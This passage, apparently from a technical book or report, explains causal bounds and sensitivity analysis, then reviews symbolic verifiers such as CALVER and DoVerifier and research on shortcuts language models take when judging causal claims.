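Another complaint about graphs is that an arrow is either there or not. *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019), a review on a Columbia University statistics blog, calls such statements "if-then" rather than "how much" and argues that both kinds are necessary. People who disagree about whether an arrow is missing may still agree on how much it could matter.

Bounds give the range of effects that the data allow. In the table, 320 of the 500 pupils with tablets passed. With tablets, anywhere from none to all of the other 500 could have passed, so between 320 and 820 of the 1,000 pupils would pass if everyone had one. By the same reasoning, between 230 and 730 would pass if nobody had one. The effect of tablets therefore lies between −41 percentage points (320 against 730) and +59 percentage points (820 against 230).

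That range requires no assumptions about the graph. Bounds of this kind are always 100 points wide and include zero, so observational data without causal assumptions can never show that a treatment works on average. Modest assumptions narrow the bounds. In the imperfect lottery above, 40% of pupils at winning schools did not use tablets and 10% at losing schools did, so the range for the average effect is at most 40 + 10 = 50 points wide, even if tablets help some pupils and harm others. Better compliance would narrow this range further, but a larger sample would not.

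Sensitivity analysis starts from the estimate and asks how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn it. If a factor affects passing equally with and without tablets, the gap it creates is

$$\text{false gap} = \text{difference in how common the factor is} \times \text{its effect on passing}$$

Wealth is 60 points more common among schools with tablets and raises the pass rate by 30 points, so it accounts for the whole 18-point gap (0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). A factor only 30 points more common among those schools would have to raise the pass rate by 60 points to do the same. Another study might find the same gap between schools that were equally wealthy. If the strongest hidden factor a critic could plausibly suspect were 40 points more common among tablet schools and raised the pass rate by 20 points, it would explain 8 of the 18 points. The critic would have to explain the other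 10 in some other way.

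## Checking reasoning automatically against a causal graph

Once someone has drawn a causal graph, a program can find the back-door paths, test a proposed adjustment set and recompute an effect in milliseconds. Before it can check reasoning written in prose, a person or a language model has to put the graph, the question and the answer into a fixed format.

A symbolic verifier is a program that checks such formalised steps by fixed rules. In Causal-Audit, the model that proposed a causal link also approved it. A symbolic verifier avoids this problem because its rules don't depend on any model's output. But it checks only the information entered in the format, usually by a language model.

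### Six slots and six checks

CALVER, a symbolic verifier that Vaidya and colleagues published in August 2026, has a language model write its reasoning in six labelled slots. The record of one attempt is called a trace.

Suppose the question is which variables to hold fixed when estimating the effect of tablets on passing. In the graph, wealth affects both tablets and passing, tablets affect passing through attention, and sleep also affects passing. Holding wealth fixed is a valid answer, and so is holding both wealth and sleep fixed. Holding attention fixed is invalid because attention is an effect of the tablets. This is a worked example from the CALVER paper, with tablets and schools in place of its letters, and two of the traces would score as follows:

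| Slot | What the program checks | Answer: wealth and sleep | Answer: attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph | the graph is readable and matches the one in use | pass | pass |
| Query | the cause, effect and task are the ones in the question | pass | pass |
| Strategy | the proposed set is a valid adjustment set | pass | fail |
| Derivation record | the trace names an operation in the right format | pass | pass |
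| Computed result | the program gets the same result when it recomputes it | pass | fail |
| Answer | the final answer follows from the result | pass | fail |
| Score | | 6 | 3 |

CALVER scores several traces for the same question, usually eight, without access to a reference answer, and returns the answer from the highest-scoring one. If traces tie, it uses the earliest.

CALVER checks only the format of the derivation record and ignores any prose around the slots. One published trace gives its method as "node_insertion", which is not a standard rule of causal inference, but it still has the highest score in its group because its answer is right. CALVER therefore tests whether an answer is valid, so a lucky guess in the right format scores as well as a careful argument.

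A full score of 6 is fairly good evidence that an answer is right. In a test with 2,376 traces about whether an effect was above zero, 585 traces scored 6, and 534 of those (91%) had the right answer. In 45 of the 51 errors, the true effect was so close to zero that the rounding tolerance could flip the answer. In the other six, the model had included the treatment in its own adjustment set. Two extra conditions exclude all 51 errors. A lower score is much weaker evidence that an answer is wrong, since only 45% of the correct traces scored 6. Many of the other correct traces had left out or garbled a slot.

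### Why voting fails

The usual way to choose among several sampled answers is to take the most common one. This works well when a question has one right answer, but many questions about adjustment have several.

Suppose a model gives a valid answer 60% of the time, spread evenly over four adjustment sets, and gives the same invalid answer the other 40% of the time. Each valid set then gets about 15% of the votes, and the invalid one wins. More samples make this worse. A theorem in the CALVER paper implies that the chance of a valid answer winning a vote among *K* samples is at most

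$$4e^{-K/32}$$

which is below 1% from 192 samples on. A perfect checker needs only one valid answer among the samples. With eight samples, it would succeed with probability $1 - 0.4^8$, or 99.9%.

Vaidya and colleagues tested this on 126 problems from CLEAR, a benchmark of questions about causal graphs. They chose problems that can have several valid answers. Three versions of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, generated the attempts. Every method in the table chose from the same sets of up to eight attempts.

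| How the answer was chosen | Valid answers (%) |
|---|---|
| CALVER | 42.1 |
| Majority vote | 30.9 |
| Reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer | 30.5 |
| The model's own confidence | 30.1 |
| Model judge | 27.4 |
| First attempt | 24.8 |
| CALVER with only the format checks | 23.5 |
| Ceiling: at least one attempt was valid | 51.8 |

With only the format checks, CALVER did worse than taking the first attempt, so its advantage comes from the causal test. The advantage grew with the number of attempts. With 32 attempts, CALVER reached 57.9% and voting reached 32.5% for one version of the model.

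A larger judge did not help much. On a separate, harder set of 498 problems, Qwen2.5 72B chose a valid answer 8.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for voting and a ceiling of 23.1%. It did write sensible criticisms, though, and sometimes identified a back-door path that the answer had missed. A 12B judge gave its top mark to 78% of the attempts. The paper gives no CALVER score for these problems. Both judges are 2024 models, and today's much stronger models might do better.

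CALVER's lead on CLEAR is also less impressive than it looks, because the program that selects the answers and the program that grades them apply the same definition of validity to the same graph. Anyone who has the graph can find a valid adjustment set with a standard algorithm, without a language model. CALVER is more useful when the graph has to come from text.

### Searching for a derivation

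Models often express a causal quantity as a formula, and two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. He, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification*, present DoVerifier, a program that tries to turn one formula into another with the do-calculus and ordinary probability rules. The do-calculus is a set of three rules by Pearl for rewriting expressions that contain *do*:

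1. Add or drop an observation if it is irrelevant to the outcome, given everything else in the expression.
2. Swap an intervention for an observation, or the reverse, if no open back-door path connects that variable to the outcome.
3. Add or drop an intervention if it does not affect the outcome, given everything else in the expression.

Each rule has an exact condition, which is a d-separation test on the graph after deleting certain arrows.

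Suppose the reference answer for the tablet model is $P(s \mid t, w)$, the chance of passing given tablets and wealth. A language model instead writes $P(s \mid do(t), do(g), w)$, where *g* is whether the head teacher likes gadgets. A program that compares the two formulas character by character would mark this wrong. But liking gadgets affects passing only through tablets, and *do(t)* already fixes those, so rule 3 removes *do(g)*. Holding wealth fixed blocks the only back-door path, so rule 2 replaces *do(t)* with *t*:

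$$P(s \mid do(t), do(g), w) = P(s \mid do(t), w) = P(s \mid t, w)$$

DoVerifier applies every permitted rewrite to one formula, then to each of the results, and so on. If it reaches the other formula, the sequence of steps is a proof that the two are equal in the given graph. If it hits its limit of 20 steps without reaching it, the two may still be equal.

He and colleagues used it to mark answers from four small models on CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions. The table shows the percentage of answers each method accepted.

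| Model | Exact match | GPT-4o as judge | DoVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 60 | 73 |
| Mistral 7B | 58 | 80 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 88 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemma 7B | 80 | 58 | 84 |

The judge, GPT-4o, rejected some answers that matched the reference exactly. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 88% of the answers were exact matches, but the judge accepted only 66%, so at least 22% of all answers must have been exact matches that it rejected. He et al. suspect that including the graph in the judge's prompt distracted it. The table doesn't measure DoVerifier's accuracy, because an answer counts as correct when DoVerifier can derive it. Readers can trust its acceptances because each comes with a proof.

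This kind of marking needs a reference answer, which nobody has for a new claim. He and colleagues therefore also had the program send each model a hint, for example that its formula holds a mediator fixed, and let the model try again. The share of accepted answers rose from 73% to 93% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 84% to 87% for Gemma. They acknowledge that part of the gain may come from simply asking twice. The hints also don't depend on the original question, so a revised formula can be valid but answer a different question.

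Vaidya and colleagues found another way to do without the reference answer. They had DoVerifier try to prove each of eight sampled formulas and took the earliest one with a proof. On 240 questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 49.6% for the first attempt to 80.0%.

### From prose to graph

When the only input is text, CALVER checks each answer against the graph the model produced, so a trace can be consistent but wrong. Suppose a model is given the tablet argument and produces a graph with one arrow, from tablets to passing. From this graph it derives that no adjustment is necessary and that tablets raise the pass rate by 18 points. This trace can pass all six checks even though it repeats the argument's mistake. This is the most worrying error for detecting unsupported causal claims, because the reason a claim lacks support is often a common cause that nobody mentioned.

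A model can recover most of the graph and still answer the causal question wrongly. Suppose a graph has three arrows among wealth, tablets and passing, plus 20 arrows irrelevant to the question. A model that omits only the arrow from wealth to passing recovers 22 of the 23 arrows, for an F1 of 0.98, but will wrongly conclude that no adjustment is needed. A model that gets the three relevant arrows right can answer correctly even if it gets the other 20 wrong.

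To measure how much this matters, Vaidya and colleagues described published causal networks in words at three levels of directness. The most direct description of a three-protein network includes the sentence "PKC has a direct effect on PKA and Raf." The middle version describes the mechanisms without listing arrows, and the least direct is an ordinary narrative, which may contain irrelevant details. Qwen2.5 7B had to write a graph and propose an adjustment set. The researchers then graded the chosen answer against the original graph, which was not given to CALVER.

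| | Arrows stated | Mechanisms described | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph exactly right | 83% | 37% | 34% |
| Majority vote correct | 50.8% | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| CALVER correct | 75.0% | 45.5% | 50.9% |
| CALVER's gain over voting | 24.2 points | 14.2 points | 17.6 points |
| At least one attempt correct | 79.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |

CALVER kept much of its advantage even when most graphs contained an error, presumably because many errors were in arrows that didn't affect the answer. Still, about half of its choices on the narratives were wrong. CALVER always returns one of the attempts, and in about nine out of ten of those cases none was correct. Its score also doesn't flag a wrong answer that fits a wrong graph.

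Ordinary prose would probably be harder. A language model wrote the two less direct versions, and the researchers kept only the 91 of 132 narratives from which an automatic extractor could recover the original graph exactly. When they relaxed this filter, the model got only about 21% of the graphs exactly right, and CALVER's accuracy fell to about 40%. Even the relaxed filter selects texts that describe most of the graph, whereas the papers Saklad and colleagues collected omit some variables entirely.

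### One graph or many

Instead of checking every answer against its own graph, a program can merge the graphs from all the attempts into one and solve the problem exactly. Vaidya and colleagues compared the two approaches on a different set of texts, with 153 cases at each level:

| | Arrows stated | Mechanisms described | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph exactly right | 61.0% | 67.4% | 17.2% |
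| One merged graph, solved exactly | 92.8% | 96.7% | 83.7% |
| CALVER | 83.7% | 82.4% | 85.6% |

The exact solver has an advantage because it computes a new answer, while CALVER can only choose from the answers it receives. Vaidya and colleagues recommend using one graph when the text states the causal structure clearly and checking every candidate when the model's readings differ. Their results support using one graph for clear texts, but the case for checking every candidate is weaker because CALVER's two-point lead on the narratives is well within the margin of error (95% interval: −4.6 to +9.2 points).

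It is also hard to tell when a graph is wrong, because attempts that misread a text tended to misread it in the same way. On a scale from 0 to 1, median agreement among graphs from different attempts was 0.92 for the narratives, almost as high as the 1.00 for the more direct texts. Agreement among samples from one model is therefore weak evidence that the graph is right.

Qwen2.5 7B wrote the traces in both of these text experiments, and the largest model that wrote traces in the CALVER paper had 32 billion parameters. Both models are now old, and larger current models would probably extract more accurate graphs. Extraction alone would not fix the tablet argument, though, because its text never mentions wealth, so a model would have to supply that variable itself.

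### Training models to write the graph first

Another approach is to train a model to write down a causal graph before it answers. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Causal Reasoning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a version called CDCR-SFT, short for causal-DAG construction and reasoning with supervised fine-tuning. Its training data come from CLadder, and it also gets its best result on CLadder.

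CLadder has about 10,000 questions covering all three rungs of Pearl's ladder. Its makers started with causal graphs and formal questions about them, used a program to compute the exact answers, and translated everything into English, according to *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025). Each variable has only two values and the English comes from templates, as *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains.

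One question describes an invented world where poverty affects both cholera and whether people like spicy food. Liking spicy food affects cholera, and a household's water company affects whether its members like spicy food. Nobody has recorded poverty. Among people with the local water company, 64% get cholera and 50% like spicy food. Among everyone else, the figures are 66% and 45%. The water company can serve as an instrumental variable, so the effect of liking spicy food on cholera is

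$$\frac{0.66 - 0.64}{0.45 - 0.50} = -0.4$$

In this world, liking spicy food makes cholera less likely. A model that relied on prior information about cholera would have no basis for that conclusion.

To make training examples, Li and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model than the ones they were training, questions from CLadder with their correct graphs. It described each graph in words, then reasoned from it to an answer. After checking the answers against CLadder's, they had 6,357 examples, which they expanded to about 25,000 by shuffling the order of the variables and arrows. They then trained four small models and tested them on CLadder questions they had held back. As a control, they trained the same models on questions and answers without graphs or reasoning.

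| Model | Best prompting method | Trained on answers only | Trained to write the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.88% | 87.25% | 95.33% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 74.29% | 74.87% | 92.44% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.60% | 67.58% | 92.76% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 52.26% | 69.57% | 72.51% |

The 95.33% is slightly above the human score of 94.8% that Li and colleagues cite. For Llama, practice with CLadder's questions and answers added about 14 of the 22 points gained, and the graphs added the other eight. The graphs mattered much more for Mistral and the DeepSeek model. The score is no longer remarkable, since He and colleagues note that some leading models come close to the maximum on CLadder.

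Little of the improvement carried over to other tests. On 212 questions from WIQA, which asks how a change would affect a process described in a short passage, the trained Llama scored 55.66%, compared with 52.36% for the best prompting method, a difference of seven questions. On HaluEval, which tests whether models can recognise made-up information, its score rose from 51.73% to 54.93%. Training on answers alone made Llama worse on both tests, so writing the graph helped. But a model that gets 95% on CLadder can still do poorly on questions about ordinary passages.

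A CLadder question lists every arrow and states that its world is "without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships", so a model never has to suspect a common cause that the text leaves out. The model also avoids the other main difficulties with the tablet argument. It doesn't have to notice that "engaged" has two meanings or decide whether a school bought tablets before or after it became wealthy, and because it answers yes or no, it never has to say that the evidence is insufficient.

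*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) points out that tests based on everyday causes mix up causal knowledge with causal reasoning, since a model can answer from familiar patterns of language. CLadder's artificial setting makes that harder. But anyone who checks real arguments needs both the reasoning to see that a common cause would undermine the claim and the knowledge to suspect that school wealth might be one.

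CALVER showed no gain over voting on CLadder, where their accuracies stayed within two points of each other across nine sets of attempts. Vaidya and colleagues had predicted this because a yes-or-no question has only one right answer, so correct votes can't be split among different answers.

### Checking claims against one another

Often nobody has a causal graph that both sides accept. *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility* (Jahn and Janzing, 2026) proposes a check that doesn't need one. It tests whether a source's own causal claims are compatible with each other, given the correlations in the data.

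Suppose a source makes claims about a school's budget (*X*), its tablet use (*Y*) and its exam scores (*Z*), all measured in standard deviations. It says that raising the budget by one unit raises tablet use by $\alpha_1$ and scores by $\alpha_2$, and that raising tablet use by one unit raises scores by $\alpha_3$. These are total effects, so $\alpha_2$ includes whatever the budget does to scores by way of tablets. If $\gamma_1$, $\gamma_2$ and $\gamma_3$ are the corresponding direct effects, then, as Jahn and Janzing show,

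$$\alpha_1 = \gamma_1 \qquad \alpha_2 = \gamma_2 + \gamma_1\gamma_3 \qquad \alpha_3 = \gamma_3$$

The three claims therefore determine a complete model of the three variables.

Now suppose that every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and that the source treats each correlation as a causal effect, so all three α's are 0.5. Then $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_3$ are 0.5, and $\gamma_2$ is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. In this model tablets and scores are correlated for two reasons, because tablets affect scores and because the budget affects both. Together these produce a correlation of

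$$\gamma_3 + \gamma_1\gamma_2 = 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.25 = 0.625$$

But the observed correlation between tablets and scores is 0.5. To keep all three claims, the source has to assume that a hidden factor also affects tablets and scores and lowers their correlation by exactly 0.125. This could happen, but it would be quite a coincidence.

The compatibility score measures such coincidences:

$$\text{comp} = \sum_{i<j} \left( C^{\text{biv}}_{ij} - C^{\text{mult}}_{ij} \right)$$

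For each pair of variables, $C^{\text{biv}}$ is the square of the correlation left unexplained by the claimed effect between those two alone, and $C^{\text{mult}}$ is the square of the correlation left unexplained by the complete model. In the example, each claimed effect fully explains its own correlation, so every $C^{\text{biv}}$ is zero. The complete model leaves 0.125 unexplained for one pair, so the score is −0.125², or about −0.016.

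Jahn and Janzing treat a negative score as evidence that some of the claims are wrong. They assume a complete model should not need more hidden confounding than the separate pairs, because it includes common causes that the pairs leave out, such as the budget. They prove that true claims score above zero on average if direct effects are equally likely to be positive or negative, and are independent of one another and of the hidden causes. The method also requires linear effects, no cycles and a claim about every pair of variables.

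A positive score is inconclusive, and a higher one is not necessarily better. Keep the two claims about the budget and change only the claimed effect of tablets on scores:

| Claimed effect of tablets on scores | Compatibility score |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.016 |
| 0.2 | +0.08 |
| 0 | +0.19 |
| −1 | +1.25 |

The claim that tablets do enormous harm gets the best score. Jahn and Janzing suggest that someone with an incomplete list of claims could fill the gaps by choosing the values that maximise the score. That would not work in the tablet example without an added limit, because the score keeps rising as the claimed effect becomes more extreme.

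The score helps catch a source that treats every correlation as a causal effect. Such a source leaves nothing unexplained in any pair, so its score cannot be above zero.

Jahn and Janzing tried the method on ten language models. They gave each model the correlations among seven facts about countries, including literacy, income, smoking and life expectancy, and asked for the size of the effect in all 21 pairs. Stronger models tended to score higher, but many models scored below zero, while random numbers of a similar size scored above zero. These models may have scored poorly because they stayed too close to the correlations they had been shown.

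Another version of the check uses claims about whether one variable affects another and whether the pair has a hidden common cause, without effect sizes. It assumes that effects never cancel exactly, which rules out cases like the hiker and the boulder. Under this assumption, a source that says A affects B and B affects C must also say that A affects C. The incompatibility score is the smallest number of changes that would make all the claims consistent, which Jahn and Janzing estimate with a faster, approximate method. Only one set of claims from the language models was fully consistent, and it claimed an effect and a hidden common cause for every pair. Contradictions are hard to find when a source claims every possible relationship, so Jahn and Janzing warn against judging a set of claims by its consistency alone.

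## Shortcuts language models take when they judge causation

The simplest way to check a causal claim automatically is to give a language model the argument and ask whether the conclusion is justified. The model acts as a judge, and its verdict can be right even if it depends little on the argument. A judge that rejects every causal claim that cites a correlation will be right about the tablet argument and many other careless ones, but it will also wrongly reject the claim when the evidence is a lottery among 400 schools.

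Counting correct verdicts on ordinary arguments doesn't reveal a shortcut like this. Researchers look for one by changing a single feature of the input. If they change something irrelevant, such as the names of the variables, the verdict should stay the same. If they change what the text says about causes, the verdict should follow. (Judges can also give way when a user objects, which is a separate weakness.)

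### Correlations between letters

Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, built a test called Corr2Cause in which knowledge of the world is no help, because the variables are only letters. A typical item, slightly reworded, is:

> A closed system has three variables. A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, but A and B are independent. Does A directly cause C?

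"Closed" means that there are no hidden variables. The answer is yes. If C were a mediator between A and B, or their common cause, A and B would be correlated, assuming that effects never cancel exactly. They aren't, so C must be a collider, with arrows from both A and B. If the system has only two variables, A and B, and they are correlated, it doesn't follow that A directly causes B, because B could cause A.

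A program built the items from all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables. It used d-separation to work out which correlations and independences each graph implies, then grouped the graphs that imply the same ones. A causal claim counts as valid only if it is true of every graph in the group. The full collection has 207,972 items, and about 15% of the claims in the test set are valid.

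Jin and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest of which was GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. The table compares the two highest scores with three ways of answering without reading the question:

| | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 84.8% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 15.2% | 0.26 |
| Tossing a coin | 50% | 0.23 |
| GPT-4 | 64.6% | 0.29 |
| BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another | 78.5% | 0.33 |

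GPT-4's answers depended heavily on the type of relation in the question. It rejected every claim that one variable directly causes another. Its accuracy on those claims was still at least 83% because most of them were invalid, and those answers alone might have made it seem cautious. But it accepted about 86% of the claims that two variables have a common cause, although only about 10% of them were valid.

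The best model fine-tuned on Corr2Cause, a version of RoBERTa, reached an F1 of 0.95. Its F1 fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the claims, for example from "A causes something else which causes B" to "A influences B through some mediator(s)". It fell to 0.68 when they kept the wording but renamed A, B and C as Z, Y and X. Another model's F1 fell from 0.90 to 0.32 after the renaming. Some phrases in the training items, such as "a cause for" and "for D but", occurred far more often in invalid claims than in valid ones, so a model could score well by learning these phrases.

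Jin and colleagues also had GPT-4 turn items into everyday stories with explanations, and one explanation gives a bad reason for a correct conclusion. The story describes a closed system of two correlated variables, ice cream sales and swimming pool attendance. The explanation correctly concludes that sales need not affect attendance, but the reason it gives is that hot weather could increase both. A closed system has no third variable, so the valid reason is that attendance might affect sales.

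Newer models are much better at formal causal questions. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) tests o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out their reasoning before they answer, on Corr2Cause. It divides the task into smaller steps instead of fine-tuning the models. On CLadder, which provides the causal graph and requires a calculation, *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* reports 55.5% correct answers for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 91.7% for GPT-5.2 and 94.7% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.2 scored only 58.6% on one type of question, where GPT-5.5 scored 94.5%. If a current model misjudges a simple causal argument, it is therefore unlikely to be because it doesn't know the formal rules. It may fail to apply them when the text contains an easier cue.

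### Order of mention and order in time

One such cue is which event the text mentions first. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on sentences about invented events, such as "event67 occurred prior to event71". They had drawn a causal graph of the 100 events, but these sentences described only their order in time. They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to three options for a pair of events: X causes Y, Y causes X, or neither. Random guessing would pick each option a third of the time.

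In one version of the training text, the earlier event always came first in the sentence ("X preceded Y"). In another, the later event came first ("Y followed X"). The table shows how often the model chose the option that X causes Y, for pairs where X happened earlier:

| Training sentences | Test wording: "X causes Y" | Test wording: "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X preceded Y" | 92.6% | 1.9% |
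| "Y followed X" | 0% | 100% |

The model had learned little beyond which name comes first. After reading that X happened before Y, it usually preferred "X is caused by Y" to "Y is caused by X", even though the first sentence makes the later event the cause. It also tended to put X first when the test sentences used phrases with no causal meaning, such as "X is related to Y".

Ordinary text may encourage this habit. Joshi and colleagues took 40 familiar causal pairs, such as smoking and cancer, and searched a large collection of training text for passages that mention the cause and effect close together. The cause came first 60.8% of the time. Larger versions of Llama 2 relied on the order of mention as much as smaller ones, but the habit weakened considerably when as few as 10% of the training sentences used the opposite order.

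When the order of mention was fully mixed, the models relied on order in time instead, and inferred from "X happened before Y" that X causes Y. This is the *post hoc* fallacy, and the largest model committed it more often than the smallest. When the only options were that X causes Y or that it doesn't, the smallest model chose "causes" for 71.3% of the pairs. For 76.9% of the pairs, the same model also concluded that the later event did not cause the earlier one, which order in time does justify. Guessing would have given 50%.

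In every pair used to measure the *post hoc* error, X causes Y in the researchers' graph. The models' answers were therefore true but unsupported, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as correct.

Joshi and colleagues reduced the error by adding explicit statements about which events do and do not cause each other. The model then mostly chose "no causal relation" for pairs without such a statement. But the text doesn't support that answer either, and it is false for these pairs. The test had no option for "cannot be determined from the text", which is the answer a checker would need for them.

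The smallest model also failed to use statements that do support a causal claim. In some training text, event Y, which had no other causes, would not have happened without X. The model inferred that X causes Y only 28.7% of the time, slightly below chance. This result is less certain because some of the published sentence patterns are garbled, including a question about whether X would happen if X did not happen.

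### Stories told backwards or against common sense

Joshi and colleagues tested what a model learns in training. A model that judges causation is usually given the text, as in *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* by Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2024). They started with a chain of events, had a language model write a short story about it, and then asked whether one event in the story caused another.

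One story used to test GPT-4o works backwards from a charity fundraiser. The fundraiser was possible because a wine tasting had attracted generous patrons, and the tasting took place because an art exhibition had drawn a sophisticated crowd. The exhibition therefore led to the fundraiser. Researchers who had not seen the original causal chains reconstructed 98 of 100 correctly from such stories. GPT-4o did very well on stories told in causal order, but its accuracy fell on those told backwards, and fell further as the chains got longer. Asking it to reason step by step made little difference.

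Other stories contradict common sense. In one, a stressful job causes lack of sleep, lack of sleep makes a woman unusually cheerful, and her cheerfulness sharpens her thinking. The story implies that the job made her happier, though general knowledge suggests it didn't. On such stories, GPT-4o often gave the answer that fits general knowledge.

Yamin and colleagues repeated this test with chains from CauseNet, the collection of causal claims from the web. They used the model's own answers to decide which cause-effect pairs conflicted with what it had learned in training. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

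| Story | Cause-effect pair | Asked directly | Asked to reason step by step | Read off an extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | fits the model's knowledge | 99.8 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| | conflicts with it | 67.2 | 73.1 | 98.7 |
| Joined from web sentences | fits the model's knowledge | 90.9 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
| | conflicts with it | 52.1 | 57.6 | 93.2 |

For the last column, the model wrote down the causal order of all the events in the story as a graph, and the researchers read the answer directly from it. This nearly removed the effect of prior knowledge and also improved the answers for stories told backwards. But the improvement on backward stories disappeared when they gave GPT-4o both the story and its own graph and asked again. A checker that extracts a graph should therefore have a program answer from it, instead of returning it to the model with the text.

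The table probably exaggerates the advantage of the graph. In a chain, every event counts as a cause of every later one, so if the model gets the order right, using the graph gives "yes" for every question about whether an earlier event caused a later one. "Yes" is always correct for conflicting pairs, because these are pairs where the first event causes the second in the story but wouldn't according to the model's knowledge. Extracting a graph brought no clear improvement on CauseNet stories that contained forks and colliders, where the order alone isn't enough to determine the answer.

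Some of the supposed errors may also be good judgement. One CauseNet chain runs from bankruptcy to bad credit to rejection to anger. In the web sentences behind it, a lender rejects a loan application, but the anger belongs to a "serial bully" who reacts to a different kind of rejection. Because of this scene drift, a reader who denied that bankruptcy caused the bully's anger would be right. Scene drift is less likely to explain the results for the model-written stories, which are more coherent. Accuracy on those stories still fell from 99.8% to 67.2%.

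### Effects where there are none

Psychologists study how people see causes in unrelated events with a contingency judgment task. A participant reads a series of cases, each saying whether a possible cause was present and whether an outcome followed, and then rates how effective the cause is. One list written for language models describes 32 patients with an illness:

| | Recovered | Did not recover | Recovery rate |
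|---|---|---|---|
| Took the medicine | 13 | 13 | 50% |
| Did not take it | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The contingency is the difference between the two recovery rates:

$$\Delta P = P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{medicine}) - P(\text{recovery} \mid \text{no medicine}) = \frac{13}{26} - \frac{3}{6} = 0$$

Someone who looks only at the recoveries sees 13 with the medicine and 3 without it, and may conclude that it works. (The paper's own summary of this list has 13 of 16 patients recovering in each group, which also gives a contingency of zero.)

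Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave 1,000 such lists, each with 20 to 100 patients and no contingency, to three models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) published a more detailed analysis of the same task and models under the same main title. The prompt told each model to answer as a doctor or medical researcher and to rate the treatment from 0 ("non-effective") through 50 ("quite effective") to 100 ("totally effective"). The 2025 paper reports these results over ten runs:

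| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

The treatments included established drugs such as paracetamol, alternative remedies such as acupuncture, and invented products such as "Glimber" for "Drizzlemorn" disorder. The models rated invented treatments no lower than real ones, and if anything slightly higher, so prior medical knowledge, which could explain a high rating for paracetamol, doesn't explain the results.

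Carro and colleagues treat any rating above 0 as a sign of bias, which is too strict. With 26 treated and 6 untreated patients, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 44 points either way, so the list can't show that the medicine is useless. The scale also starts at zero, so any uncertainty raises the average. The researchers acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers. But uncertainty doesn't justify an average of 76 for a medicine whose patients did no better than untreated ones.

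It isn't clear what produced these ratings. The treatment didn't work in any of the lists, so GPT-4o mini may have ignored the data and might have answered 75 for any list. The prompt also allowed only a number as the answer, so the models had no space to count patients and compare the rates. The 2025 paper suggests adding treatments that work and letting models reason step by step.

The 2024 paper also tested superstitions. One prompt mentions the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, then adds two witnesses. One witness had bad luck before the mirror broke, and the other's had a more ordinary explanation. Each model then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The averages were 57 for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. These numbers are weak evidence of a causal illusion, because the question is about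 association. People sometimes have bad luck whether or not they break a mirror, so the right answer is above 0.

### How far the results apply to newer models

Most of these experiments used models that are now two or three years old:

| Result | Models in the experiment | Evidence from newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Near-chance scores on Corr2Cause | 17 models up to GPT-4 (2023) | out of date for formal questions in general, judging by GPT-5.5's score on CLadder |
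| Order of mention taken as causal order | Llama 2 | a related effect in the active-passive test on chain links, which included o1 and DeepSeek R1 |
| *Post hoc* inference | Llama 2 | not repeated |
| Errors on stories told backwards or against common sense | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 8B | not repeated, but GPT-5.1 has trouble with chains |
| High ratings at zero contingency | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | not repeated; the 2025 paper used the same models |

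Allein and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 did not consistently infer causal chains from the climate reports. They did not vary the order of events or use examples that contradict common sense, so their result doesn't show whether the shortcuts persist in this model.

A current model could easily compute the two recovery rates if the prompt let it, but high scores on CLadder don't show that it would do so unprompted while judging a long argument. Anyone who uses a model as a judge can test it on their own material by reversing the order of the sentences or replacing familiar names with invented ones, then checking whether the verdicts change.

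### Are language models causal parrots?

Some researchers doubt that language models reason about causes at all. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) start from the theorem that observational data alone cannot settle causal questions. Language models learn from text without intervening in the world, yet they often answer causal questions correctly. The researchers argue that the models can do this because the text already contains the answers.

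Zečević and colleagues give the example that temperature falls as altitude rises. A scientist could infer this from measurements at many places, with some assumptions. A language model can learn it from an encyclopedia article, because sentences stating the fact are common. Zečević and colleagues call such patterns "correlations of causal facts" and describe them formally with a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables can themselves be facts about other causal models. On this view, a language model that answers correctly is reciting, like a parrot. It also picks up false statements from its training text, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

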